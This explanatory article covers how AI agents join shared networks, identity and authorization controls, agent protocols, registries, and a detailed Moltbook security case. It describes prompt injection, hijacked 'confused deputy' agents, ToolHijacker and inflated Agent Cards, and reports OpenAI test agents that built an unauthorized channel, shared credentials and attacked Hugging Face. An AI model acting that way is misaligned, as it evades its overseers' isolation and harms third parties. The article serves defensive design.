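# Connecting AI Agents to a Shared Network Through an API, and Controlling Which Agents May Join

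## What it means for an AI agent to join a shared network

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or running code. An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, and each request a program makes is called an API call. For example, a weather service's API might accept a city and a date and return a forecast.

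A shared network is a service through which agents with different owners exchange messages, data or work. The network operator runs the service and sets its rules. An agent's owner is the person or organization that runs the agent and is responsible for it, while its principal is whoever the agent acts for in a given task. The owner and principal are often the same, but a travel company may own a booking agent that acts for one customer after another. To join the network, an agent needs a credential, which is data it presents to prove its identity or permissions. It then accesses the network through API calls.

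*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an AI agent works. The agent takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further context, processes the results, may act, and returns a response. It may repeat this loop many times in one task. On a shared network, much of the context it fetches is text that other people's agents wrote.

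Agents can share several kinds of things over a network. The simplest is a message, such as a retailer's agent asking a haulier's agent whether a lorry is free on Thursday. Agents can also share tasks, as when the retailer's agent hands customs paperwork to a broker's agent, which returns the completed forms. A warehouse's agent shares data when it publishes its stock levels for others to query. A common memory is a store that many agents write to and read from over time, so if one agent notes that a depot shuts at five, others can still use that note to plan deliveries a month later. Votes combine many outputs into one decision. For example, ten agents might each judge whether a parcel arrived damaged, with the majority view determining the refund.

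Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, that one agent's output may become another's instruction, evidence, memory or ground for payment. An error that a single owner could have contained can then spread across agents and organizations and persist. If the note about the depot is wrong, it keeps misdirecting lorries after the agent that wrote it has left.

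### Authentication, authorization and monitoring

Suppose an agent asks the network to cancel booking 4471. Authentication establishes which agent is making the request. Authorization determines whether that agent may cancel that booking. Monitoring records what agents do after they join and checks the record for signs of trouble, such as four hundred cancellations in an hour from an agent that normally makes two, even if it had permission for each one.

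Some common credentials blur these distinctions. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each call. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that such keys do not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains the key can call the API. Checking a key shows only that the sender holds it, and a service that treats the key as permission for everything the API offers has skipped authorization as well. The log will also name the key's rightful holder, even if someone else made the call.

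### Why an agent is not an ordinary program

Programs called one another's APIs long before AI agents existed, and most of the methods for identifying and limiting agents were designed for those earlier programs. NIST wants systems for agents to build on these methods. Whether they will be adequate depends on how agents differ from the earlier software.

An ordinary program mostly keeps instructions and data separate. If a customer enters "cancel all other bookings" as their name, a booking program simply stores it as a name. Programmers sometimes get this wrong, and attackers exploit the mistake, but someone can find the faulty line of code and repair it. A language model has no equivalent line to repair. As Zhu and colleagues explain, it processes its standing instructions, the user's request and any outside content in the same context window (the text the model reads at once), and it may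 mistake the outside content for an instruction. Prompt injection is text that someone places in an agent's input to cause this mistake. Researchers have proposed separate channels for instructions and data, but Booth and colleagues still list prompt injection among their open questions, asking both how to prevent it and how to limit the damage once it has succeeded. An agent can therefore behave quite differently after an operator has admitted it because of something it read, even if its code and credential haven't changed.

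Agents are also as easy to copy as any other program, but each copy of an agent may cast its own vote. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, had planned to extend its existing risk framework to agents. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, Kantara's discussion group found that agents needed their own framework because they have no fixed location, may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and can be cloned at scale by their owners. The number of agents on a network is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent parties behind them. Copies probably also share weaknesses, so a text that hijacks one has a fair chance of hijacking the rest.

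A reviewer can read an ordinary program's code and work out which calls it will make, but an agent receives a goal and works out the calls itself. NIST writes that agents "can unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths to achieve their goals". An agent with broad access may delete an entire dataset along the way, and even one with narrow permissions may exploit a vulnerability or obtain a credential that somebody left behind. This complicates the principle of least privilege, the standard advice to give each program only the permissions its job requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it when the required actions "might not be fully predictable". Broad permissions will lead to some unexpected actions, but strict limits will cause legitimate tasks to fail halfway.

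### Four sources of harm

An impostor acts on the network under an identity that does not belong to it. It may be a thief using a copied key or an agent that passes for a person. NIST reports that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that people commonly give agents their own logins. People who share their logins this way may not intend to deceive anyone, but the service still treats the agent as the person. Authentication is the control designed to stop impostors. It can include proof of possession, which checks that the sender holds the secret key the credential is bound to, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless by itself. NIST judges that a protocol of this type can counter many thefts.

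Authentication does not stop an attacker who has hijacked a genuine agent, because the agent passes the check with its own valid credential and then follows the instructions in the attacker's text. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends short-lived credentials and a proxy that keeps secrets from the agent. But in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), he concedes that neither measure stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program with real authority that an outsider tricks into using it on the outsider's behalf. Authorization matters more here because it limits the access that can be misused. If the hijacked agent may only relabel support tickets, the attacker can use it only to mislabel them.

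A genuine agent can also pursue a wrong goal with no attacker involved. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a definition of an "SI control incident" that covers this case. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now use for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that such an incident consists of significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the controls on an agent. An action is uninstructed if neither the agent's operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies count actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so the definition excludes hijacking.

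The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train and test agents, but their distinction between hijacked agents and agents that go wrong by themselves is useful on a shared network because the remedies differ. After a hijacking, someone has to find the planted text and the other agents that read it. If the agent went wrong by itself, there is no planted text to find, and its copies may do the same thing. However, both kinds of failure can produce identical API calls. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups both under "misaligned agent actions", together with errors that compound over a long series of steps. An operator that cannot tell the cause needs controls that work regardless of it. In its security guidance for enterprises, OpenAI asks for authorization that stays effective "when agents are mistaken or misaligned", and for actions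 that someone can audit afterwards.

A group of agents acting together can do harm that no member could do alone. The simplest case is a Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence by running many accounts that appear independent, and so wins the vote on the damaged parcel. Agents with separate owners may also collude or make the same mistake at the same time. Zhu and colleagues list covert collusion and correlated failures among the risks of systems with many agents.

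During cybersecurity evaluations, agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update reports that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigated independently and found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had set up an unauthorized communication channel. Around 700 of them joined the attack. They found working Hugging Face credentials, passed access information to one another and exploited vulnerabilities. The chair of Kantara's discussion group cited the incident as an example of agents misrepresenting themselves as people, but as recounted it is much better evidence of coordination. It is weak evidence of how often agents of unrelated owners would combine, because all of these belonged to one company and were taking a test of hacking ability. Still, these agents had to build their own channel, and a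 shared network provides one from the start.

### Inside one company, and open to outsiders

When a network serves a single company, that company issues every identity, writes the permissions and keeps the logs. Its staff can read any agent's instructions and switch off the machine it runs on. The OpenAI case shows that this control does not guarantee safety, but the company at least has the authority and means to investigate.

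A network open to outsiders lacks most of this. Zhu and colleagues point out that its members cannot be assumed to share an identity provider, authorization policy, audit mechanism or reputation system. Agents come and go, advertise unverified abilities, and pass tasks along chains that cross several organizations. The operator sees the requests that arrive at its API, but ordinarily not the model, the owner's instructions or the other services the agent is using. Moltbook, a forum on which AI agents post, is an open network, while an industry consortium that admits its members' agents under contract would fall in between. Zhu and colleagues think that a blockchain, a ledger that many parties keep jointly and none can secretly alter, could supply some of what an open network lacks, but they grant that it cannot determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or its next action safe.

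A NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues, released in February 2026, proposed a project on enterprise uses, where organizations have more control over agents and can see more of what they do. The candidate uses were helping office staff, analyzing security information, and writing and deploying software. The first effort excluded "external agents from untrusted sources", which are the hardest agents for the operator of an open network to handle. Later rounds might cover public-facing agents and those of individuals.

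The paper drew more than 600 responses. Booth and three co-authors (2026) followed on 27 October with ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should take part in decisions when the stakes rise. The rules on what an agent may do should stay separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try. A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter should preserve its actions.

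NIST intends the tenets to be used together. To guard against a confused deputy, for example, it calls for controlled delegation (passing permissions to an agent or between agents), least privilege, rules kept separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions, which always give the same answer to the same request under the same rules. A language model cannot be guaranteed to decide deterministically, which is a good reason not to let one decide on access. NIST writes that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

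The tenets are a design target, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, described a similar gap in a submission to NIST, saying that agents need fine-grained answers from an identity layer that is still maturing. NIST plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples, in a project run by its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE. In November 2026, the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments.

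The project's scope has since widened from enterprise uses to include consumer ones. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, described the change at an industry conference. The project will start with baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people, and establishing who delegated what to them. Covering consumer uses brings the project closer to open networks, perhaps halfway, because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. But a store selling to a shopper's agent deals with one stranger's agent at a time. On an open network, thousands of strangers' agents also write to one another, and the operator is responsible for the network where they meet.

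### An invented network

Rates and costs are easier to judge on a network of definite size, so the calculations from here on use a hypothetical network with invented figures. It has 2,000 owners and 20,000 agents, an average of ten per owner. Each agent makes 500 API calls a day, for a total of 10 million a day, or about 116 a second. The operator caps every agent at 60 calls a minute.

The cap is far above normal use. An agent running at full speed all day could make 86,400 calls, about 173 times its usual 500. If 116 agents did this, they would match the normal traffic of the entire network. That is fewer than six in every thousand agents, and twelve average owners would have enough between them.

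## Connecting an agent through an API

Every agent on the invented network had to join before it could make its 500 calls a day. Joining has six steps: discovery, registration, issue of a credential, connection, request and response. Networks follow nearly the same order but differ in how much they check. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, checked very little when it opened, and researchers have documented the results in unusual detail.

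### From the first request to the first accepted message

Suppose a haulier wants its agent to join the network. The agent has to learn where the network is and which requests it accepts, which is called discovery. Usually the owner gives the agent the address of the network's documentation, though some agents can search a registry, a directory of agents or services. With an ordinary program, a programmer would read the documentation and write code to match. A language model can read it and write the requests itself, which saves the haulier some work but also means that the agent starts by following text a stranger wrote.

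The agent then sends a registration request with its name, a description and usually some way to contact its owner. The agent has no credential yet, so the operator has to let anyone on the internet send this request, but can limit how often they do so. The operator can also make the agent wait until a person has claimed it or a staff member has approved it.

If the registration succeeds, the server issues a credential, usually an API key that it generates and returns in its response. It is safer for the agent to generate a key pair and send only the public key, so that the server never stores a secret that an attacker could steal.

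Once the agent has its credential, it opens a connection, normally using TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic to secure websites. The server presents a certificate, and the agent checks that it belongs to the network. Usually only the server presents a certificate, but in a variant called mutual TLS, the agent must present one too. However, *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a TLS certificate does not show who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorized its deployment.

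The agent can now make an ordinary request, such as posting a message that it has a lorry free on Thursday. The request goes to an address in the API and contains the message and the credential. Web APIs usually handle each request separately, so the agent has to send its credential every time. This lets the operator refuse an agent's next request even after accepting earlier ones.

The server answers with a status code and some text. Code 201 means that the server has created the message, 401 that the credential is missing or invalid, 403 that the agent lacks permission, and 429 that the agent has sent too many requests. Code 202 means that the server has accepted the request but has not finished the work, so an agent that treats it as success may tell its owner that a delivery is booked when the order is still in a queue. Sometimes no response arrives, and the agent cannot tell whether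 the network lost the request or the reply. If the agent sends the request again, it may book the delivery twice. The usual remedy is to give each request a unique number and reuse that number for retries, so that the server can recognize a repeat and return the original answer.

A network may require more than a valid request before it publishes an agent's message. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a study of agents on Moltbook, reproduces the instructions its agents followed there. When an agent submits a comment, Moltbook may respond with an arithmetic problem written in words and disguised with stray symbols. The agent has five minutes to send the answer, to two decimal places, in a second request. Moltbook suspends an account that fails ten times.

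### How Moltbook admitted agents

Moltbook opened at the end of January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, created it in a weekend by prompting an AI model to write the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*. To connect an agent, its owner first sent it a link to an instruction file on the site. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, examined the file on 30 January and found commands to download more files and register through the API. Moltbook then returned an API key, a claim link and a verification code. According to HOL's *Moltbook Registration*, documentation from a separate agent registry, a new agent stays in a "pending claim" state until a human owner claims it with a post on X.

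Claiming seems to have been optional, however. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. Kirk (2026), in *Agents run amok*, an analysis for the identity company Okta, writes that the key let an agent begin posting and does not mention claiming. If so, Moltbook was issuing working credentials to agents that nobody had taken responsibility for.

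The instruction file also told each agent to fetch another file from Moltbook about every four hours and follow its instructions. Willison said people had to hope that the site's owner would never abuse this arrangement and that nobody would break into the site. Early on 1 February, researchers found that outsiders could rewrite the posts that agents read on Moltbook, though they did not report that outsiders could change the instruction file.

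### The open database

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and, within minutes, found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every browser. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosting service that designs some of its keys to be public. Such a key is harmless if the customer has turned on row-level security, a set of rules about which rows of a table each requester may read or change. Moltbook had not set up these rules, so when the researchers requested the table of agents, the database returned agents' names and API keys instead of refusing the request or returning an empty list.

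The researchers found about 4.75 million exposed records, including 1.5 million agent keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The agent keys were in plain text, so anyone who copied one could post as that agent. Some of the conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, so the fault at Moltbook also exposed accounts at OpenAI, which had no part in the mistake. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out Social Media for AI Agents Is a Security Nightmare* reported that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly discovered the exposed keys separately.

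Wiz published a timeline of the repair:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer by direct message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing rules and the exposed table of agents |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
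| 00:31 | Wiz finds that outsiders can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks changes by outsiders |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with over 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

The repair was complete just under three hours after the report. It took four rounds because each secured only some of the tables. A rule that denied all access by default would have covered the tables nobody had thought of yet.

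The ability to change posts was probably more dangerous than the leak. The researchers demonstrated it by editing the title and text of a live post. Many agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, software that can give an agent access to its owner's files, passwords and online services. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, explains that agents could have followed instructions in an altered post. Wiz reported no case of this, but it questioned the integrity of every post and vote from the period.

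Securing the database did not cancel keys that had already been copied. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, reset every agent's credential and restarted on 3 February. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives both 31 January and 1 February as the date of the shutdown, but a 44-hour outage fits the later date. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so an agent that had been running unattended could not return until its owner noticed it was gone. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart had the irregular timing he associates with human prompting, compared with 36.9% overall.

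### The faults in admission

Any website can have an exposed database, and Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, said his team had found the same problem in many other applications that people had built by prompting AI. If Schlicht had configured the database correctly from the start, outsiders could not have read the keys or rewritten the posts, but they could still have joined as many times as they wanted.

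This was possible because registration had no rate limit. Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that Nagli said he could register a million agents in minutes. Unrestricted registration also undermines other limits, because every new account gets its own allowance. On the invented network, someone with a million accounts could keep each one within the cap of 60 calls a minute and still make a million calls a second, more than 8,000 times the normal traffic.

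Moltbook also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI agent. Wiz showed that a person could post as an agent with a single API request. One person could therefore pose as many agents, which is the basis of a Sybil attack.

Wiz found about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. That average may be misleading, because if claiming an agent was optional, many accounts may have had no recorded owner. At the beginning of October 2026, 7.3% of Moltbook's registered agents had a verified link to a person. If the share was the same in January, the 17,000 owners had claimed about six agents each, and nearly 1.4 million accounts had no known owner. That would be worse for the operator than 88 agents per owner, because it would have nobody to contact about most of the accounts.

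Kirk calls the database error "a side issue". He is more worried about people who connect an agent to their calendar, home controls or company systems and then let it talk to strangers' agents. His employer sells identity controls, but he is right that repairing Moltbook's database did not reduce this danger. A network operator can do little about it, since each owner decides what else their agent can access. The operator does control registration, and limiting it would have taken little effort.

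Later intervention can still help. Li found that four accounts with closely synchronized timing had produced 32% of all comments in his fourteen days of data. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform acted against them.

### Moltbook since February

On 10 March, Meta announced that it would buy Moltbook. Meta executive Vishal Shah said that Moltbook's team had established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*.

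*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study that collected data through Moltbook's API until 29 March, counted 175,036 agents that had posted or commented. By then the API allowed roughly 100 requests a minute. According to the study, Moltbook did not verify agents' authenticity, so the researchers could not tell which accounts were autonomous and which were controlled by a person.

Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an investigation by a Brazilian magazine, found 2.92 million registered agents at the beginning of October. Only 214,000 had a verified link to a human. Verification now requires the owner to confirm an email address as well as post a code on X. Exame describes the arithmetic problems as a reverse captcha, a test meant to admit machines and deter people. The barrier is weak because a person can write a program that uses an AI model to solve the problems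 and then posts whatever the person likes.

Activity has also become more concentrated. In Exame's sample, the ten most active accounts wrote 52% of the posts between June and September, up from 6% in the early weeks. Moltbook's public rules allow one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day, yet one account averaged 410 a day. Exame could not establish whether such accounts had permission to exceed the limit or whether Moltbook had stopped enforcing it.

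### Plain web APIs and the Model Context Protocol

Moltbook used a plain web API, in which the operator designs and documents its own requests. Messages flow as they did for the haulier's agent. Each operator numbers its own versions and sets its own security requirements. A plain API is therefore easy to start with, and almost any program can call one. However, agents have to learn a new set of requests for every network, and the operator has to get every security decision right without a specification to check against.

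The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how an agent connects to its tools, such as a database or a calendar. The AI developer Anthropic introduced MCP, which is now an open specification that no single vendor controls. Zou and colleagues cite surveys that put downloads of its development kits above 97 million a month in early 2026. This suggests wide use, though it doesn't measure the number of agents using MCP.

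In the 25 November 2025 version of MCP, the agent's program first sends an "initialize" request that gives the protocol version and features it supports, and the server replies with its own. The program then sends a notice that it is ready and requests a list of tools. Each entry contains the tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs. When the model picks a tool, the program sends a call with those inputs and adds the server's result to the text that the model reads next. An operator can present the network itself as a set of tools, with one for posting a message and another for reading replies, although MCP is not designed for conversation between agents.

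MCP makes authorization optional. A server that offers it over the web should follow a procedure based on OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens, and must reject tokens meant for other servers. Zou and colleagues correctly write that the core specification defines no identity for agents. They also write that it defines no mutual authentication between agents and no authorization beyond securing the connection. This understates the optional procedure, and they are proposing their own protocol to fill such gaps. Because a server with no authorization can still comply with MCP, an operator of a shared network should make the optional procedure compulsory.

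The operator also has to vet the tool descriptions, because models use them to choose tools. Zhu and colleagues cite an attack called ToolHijacker, in which an attacker adds a malicious tool document to a library, steering agents toward the attacker's tool.

### Agent2Agent and the Agent Network Protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, is a protocol for passing tasks from one agent to another. In version 0.3, from July 2025, the requesting agent fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a file that lists its address, skills and accepted types of credential. The requesting agent obtains a credential separately, because A2A does not issue any, and sends a message. The other agent either answers at once or opens a task with an ID. The task then moves through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The requesting agent can check the current state, keep a connection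 open for updates or supply an address for notifications.

This design would suit the customs paperwork described earlier. The broker's agent could accept the task on Monday, ask for a missing invoice on Tuesday and return the forms on Wednesday, without revealing its model, memory or tools to the retailer. However, a malicious agent could give a notification address inside the broker's network, and the broker's server would then send requests to machines that outsiders cannot normally reach. The broker therefore has to check each address before using it.

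A2A requires encrypted connections in production, and the receiving agent must authenticate requests using the methods listed on its card. The protocol does not specify who should get a credential or what each credential should permit. According to Zou and colleagues, it also lacks a standard identity for agents, a structured way to record delegation, and a basis for trust between organizations. An operator can supply these for its own members, but they will not carry over to another operator's network.

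The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is meant for open networks where agents have no common operator. Zou and colleagues describe one layer for identity and encryption, one for negotiating how to communicate, and one for the task itself. Each agent has a decentralized identifier, a name linked to a public key that others can look up without a central authority. In ANP's own method, the owner publishes the key on a website. The haulier's agent would sign its first request with the matching private key, and the receiving agent would fetch the public key from the haulier's site and check the signature. The two agents would then agree on a message format, negotiating in ordinary language if necessary, and start work.

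ANP's specification is a set of documents, some published as drafts, so two agents that claim to support ANP may have implemented different texts. The protocol includes more identity checking than MCP or A2A, but a valid signature shows only that the sender controls the key published on a particular website. The website's owner may be dishonest, and one owner can publish keys for thousands of agents. Zou and colleagues find that ANP's white paper covers access control and accountability less than identity and discovery, which leaves each participant to write its own rules on what unfamiliar agents may do.

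Combining these protocols creates problems that neither has alone. For example, an agent may receive a task through A2A and carry it out with a tool that it reaches through MCP. The tool's server then checks the credential of the agent that called it, but may receive no information about the agent that requested the task. Zou and colleagues cite an analysis, AgentRFC, for the general principle that security properties can hold in each protocol but fail when the protocols work together. An operator that supports both should therefore test the whole path from the original request to the final action.

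MCP and A2A have both changed their connection rules between versions. An operator should publish the versions it accepts and reject the rest, so that an agent cannot avoid a newer check by asking for an older version.

### A central gateway or direct links

Whichever protocol the agents use, the operator has to decide whether to route every request through a central gateway on its own servers or let agents find one another and exchange messages directly. A gateway can support several protocols at once. IBM's ContextForge, for example, passes on MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests.

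Control is the best reason to use a gateway. The operator can check every credential, apply the same limits to everyone and keep one log. If the haulier's agent starts sending harmful messages, the operator can stop it with one change. With direct links, the other 19,999 agents on the invented network would each have to learn of the ban and respect it. A gateway also reduces the number of agreements the 2,000 owners need, from about two million if each had to settle terms with every other to 2,000 with the operator.

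With a gateway, most owners also don't need to run a server that strangers can reach, because an agent can connect outward to collect its messages. Direct links require at least one of the two agents to accept incoming connections, and many owners manage this badly. Zou and colleagues cite a count of more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. Kirk reports that O'Reilly found some such installations with control panels that revealed API keys, private messages and full conversation histories. Those owners were running personal assistants. A haulage company with technical staff might do better, but an open network has to plan for both kinds of owner.

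The disadvantage is that everything depends on one service. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and on the invented network each of those hours would block about 417,000 calls. Running several copies in different places protects against a broken machine, but not against a bad setting that all the copies share. Moltbook's missing database rules were this kind of mistake, and they exposed every agent's key at once. Central control also made the recovery possible, since Moltbook could reset every key without asking the owners. On a network of direct links, one careless owner would have exposed fewer agents, but nobody could have reset every key.

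Simple checks at the gateway add little delay. If passing through the gateway adds 20 milliseconds to each call, a task with 30 calls in a row takes 0.6 seconds longer, which is small compared with the time a language model usually needs to choose 30 actions. Using a second model to check every message for harmful instructions would add much more. If each check took one second, the same task would take 30 seconds longer, and the operator would have to run about 116 checks at once to keep up with average traffic. Operators may want to reserve that kind of inspection for riskier messages.

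Privacy is the strongest argument for direct links. The operator of a gateway can normally read everything that passes through it, and so can anyone who breaks in. The 4,060 private conversations on Moltbook were exposed because Moltbook had stored them all, unencrypted, in one place. Agents can encrypt messages so that only the recipient can read them, but then the gateway cannot inspect them for harmful instructions. The gateway can still record who wrote to whom and when, which may itself be sensitive. For example, a sudden increase in messages between two companies' agents could reveal that the companies are negotiating a merger.

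In some networks, the operator can admit agents and issue short-lived credentials centrally, while agents that have a contract with each other exchange confidential files directly. The operator then cannot inspect those files, and removing an agent may take longer to have full effect, since other agents may accept its credential until it expires. Messages between agents without a contract would still go through the gateway, where the operator can check and stop them. No arrangement of this kind can force agents to stay on the network. Two agents that have met there can continue communicating by email or through another website, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face set up their own channel when they were supposed to have none.

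## Registering each agent and the party responsible for it

If a registry records each agent's owner and public key, the network's operator has someone to contact when an agent causes trouble. Moltbook had no such contact for most of its accounts.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) makes the general case for such records. Without them, a user may have no way to check whether a system has a safety certificate. After an incident, investigators may not know whom to investigate, and nobody may know who can shut the system down. The paper compares its proposed IDs to aircraft IDs, which can identify a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes an agent's ID from identity binding, which links the agent or its actions to a legal person, and from certification, which vouches for claims about the agent's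 properties.

### What a record holds

On the invented network, the haulier's agent might have this record:

| Field | Sample entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | agent-08817 | Distinguishes this agent from others with similar names |
| Owner | owner-0412, verified company | Shows who answers for the agent |
| Contact | Haulier's duty desk, through the operator | Reaches someone who can stop the agent |
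| Public key | 9f3c…e1 | Lets others check the agent's signatures |
| Model and version | Model M, release 3; agent version 1.4.2 | Shows which agents may share a fault |
| Declared abilities | Offer lorries, quote prices | Helps others find the agent and shows when its abilities grow |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 | Ends the record if nobody renews it |

The contact should be someone who can stop the agent at any hour, not a general inbox. The model field is most useful after something has gone wrong. For example, if release 3 of a model is found to follow instructions in a planted text, the operator can find every agent that uses that release. The record contains the agent's public key but not its private key, so a thief who copied the whole registry could not use it to impersonate the agents, as was possible with Moltbook's leaked API keys.

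Published designs leave out some of these fields. The sample registration form in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* by Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) requires a protocol, identifier, main ability, provider, version and certificate. It has no separate field for the model or a contact person.

Part of the record also appears in the Agent Card that A2A agents publish at a standard location on their websites. The version 0.3 card gives the agent's name, description, version, address and skills, and it can name the organization that provides the agent. It has no standard field for the model or an expiry date. The haulier can sign the card so that others can detect changes to it. The contents are still self-declared, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, so a dishonest owner can sign a false card.

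When agents choose partners by reading their cards, an agent can win more work by exaggerating what it can do. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave in which a malicious agent could win most of the tasks through its card alone, without faking its identity. An agent that claims to carry any freight anywhere overnight would attract the retailer's agent in the same way. Zou and colleagues propose that the supplier of each tool or skill sign a statement that the particular agent has it. The haulier's agent could then no longer advertise a customs tool it doesn't have, though the signature would not show that it uses the tool well.

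### When a changed agent is still the same agent

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent that an owner configures from it, the running process, and the permissions that someone has delegated. Each can change without the others changing. If the haulier replaces the model but keeps the instructions, tools and key, other agents see the same account, although its behavior may be different. Whether it counts as the same agent depends on what the operator wants to carry over. The haulier remains responsible for it through any of these changes, but tests of the old model provide little evidence of how the new one will behave.

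The operator usually cannot see when an agent's model changes. The haulier may not know either, if the company that hosts the model updates it under the same name. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model while its certificate stays valid. Their draft standard requires a new version number and registration for every change to an agent's software or abilities. The registration records which version the owner declared and when, but it does not show which version is running.

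Xu and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent runs on the model it claims to use. Whoever certifies the agent sends it a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that some developers could build into their models' text. The test works only for watermarked models, and an agent running on a different model could probably pass by forwarding the prompt to the model it claims to use.

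Changes to instructions are harder to judge by size, because one added sentence can make a cautious agent reckless. The record can include a hash of the instructions, a short code computed from the text that changes with any edit. The haulier could later show which instructions it had declared without publishing them. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter scheme that builds a hash of the model and software version into the agent's identifier, so any modification invalidates the identity. That seems too strict for a network where owners fix small faults every week, since each fix would erase the agent's history.

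An agent's memory may change with every message it reads, so the operator cannot require a new registration for each change. If every call on the invented network changed an agent's memory, the operator would face 10 million registrations a day. It can ask an owner to register a new version when they replace an agent's memory or load another agent's, but the registry will not show a note planted in the memory during normal use.

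A copy of an agent starts with the same model, instructions and memory as the original, then diverges as it reads different messages. If both use the same private key, nobody on the network can tell them apart. Cloud systems can give each running process its own short-lived identity, and Chan's 2024 proposal similarly attaches IDs to instances, such as a single chat session. Copies that only share one agent's workload can therefore stay under that agent's record, each with an instance number. A copy with its own account needs its own record naming the original, because otherwise its vote will look independent of the original's.

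A reasonable set of rules would separate new versions, which keep the identifier and history, from new registrations, which start again:

| Change | Requirement |
|---|---|
| New owner | New registration, and cancellation of the old one |
| New model or model release | New version and new tests |
| Edited instructions | New version, with a review if the agent's purpose changes |
| Added tool | New version and a review before use |
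| Removed tool | Updated record |
| Ordinary growth of memory | None |
| Memory replaced or imported | New version |
| Copy with its own account | New registration that names the original |

These rules increase the number of registrations a service must process. Courtney and colleagues set a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for one registration service. If every agent on the invented network changed once a week, the service would receive about 119 an hour, well within the target. But if a developer retired a model that all 20,000 agents used, processing the new versions at the target rate would take 20 hours. The draft also leaves old and new versions active together and sets no date for retiring the old one, so an operator should set one.

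### Abandoned agents and identity drift

The Kantara Initiative's risk framework covers what happens to agents' records after registration. Biometric Update mentions orphaned identities, which remain after an owner has decommissioned the agent, and dormant credentials, which an attacker can exploit. Expiry dates limit both problems. If registrations on the invented network last 90 days, the operator handles about 222 renewals a day, and an abandoned record lasts at most 90 days. However, a script can keep renewing a registration after everyone has forgotten the agent, so the operator should sometimes require the contact to reply.

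An abandoned domain name is more dangerous, because a stranger can buy it and take over any agent identity tied to it. Under the ANS draft, the registration service checks control of the domain again at every renewal and new version. A monitor also checks public records of who has registered the domain. If control has changed, the service must revoke the earlier registration.

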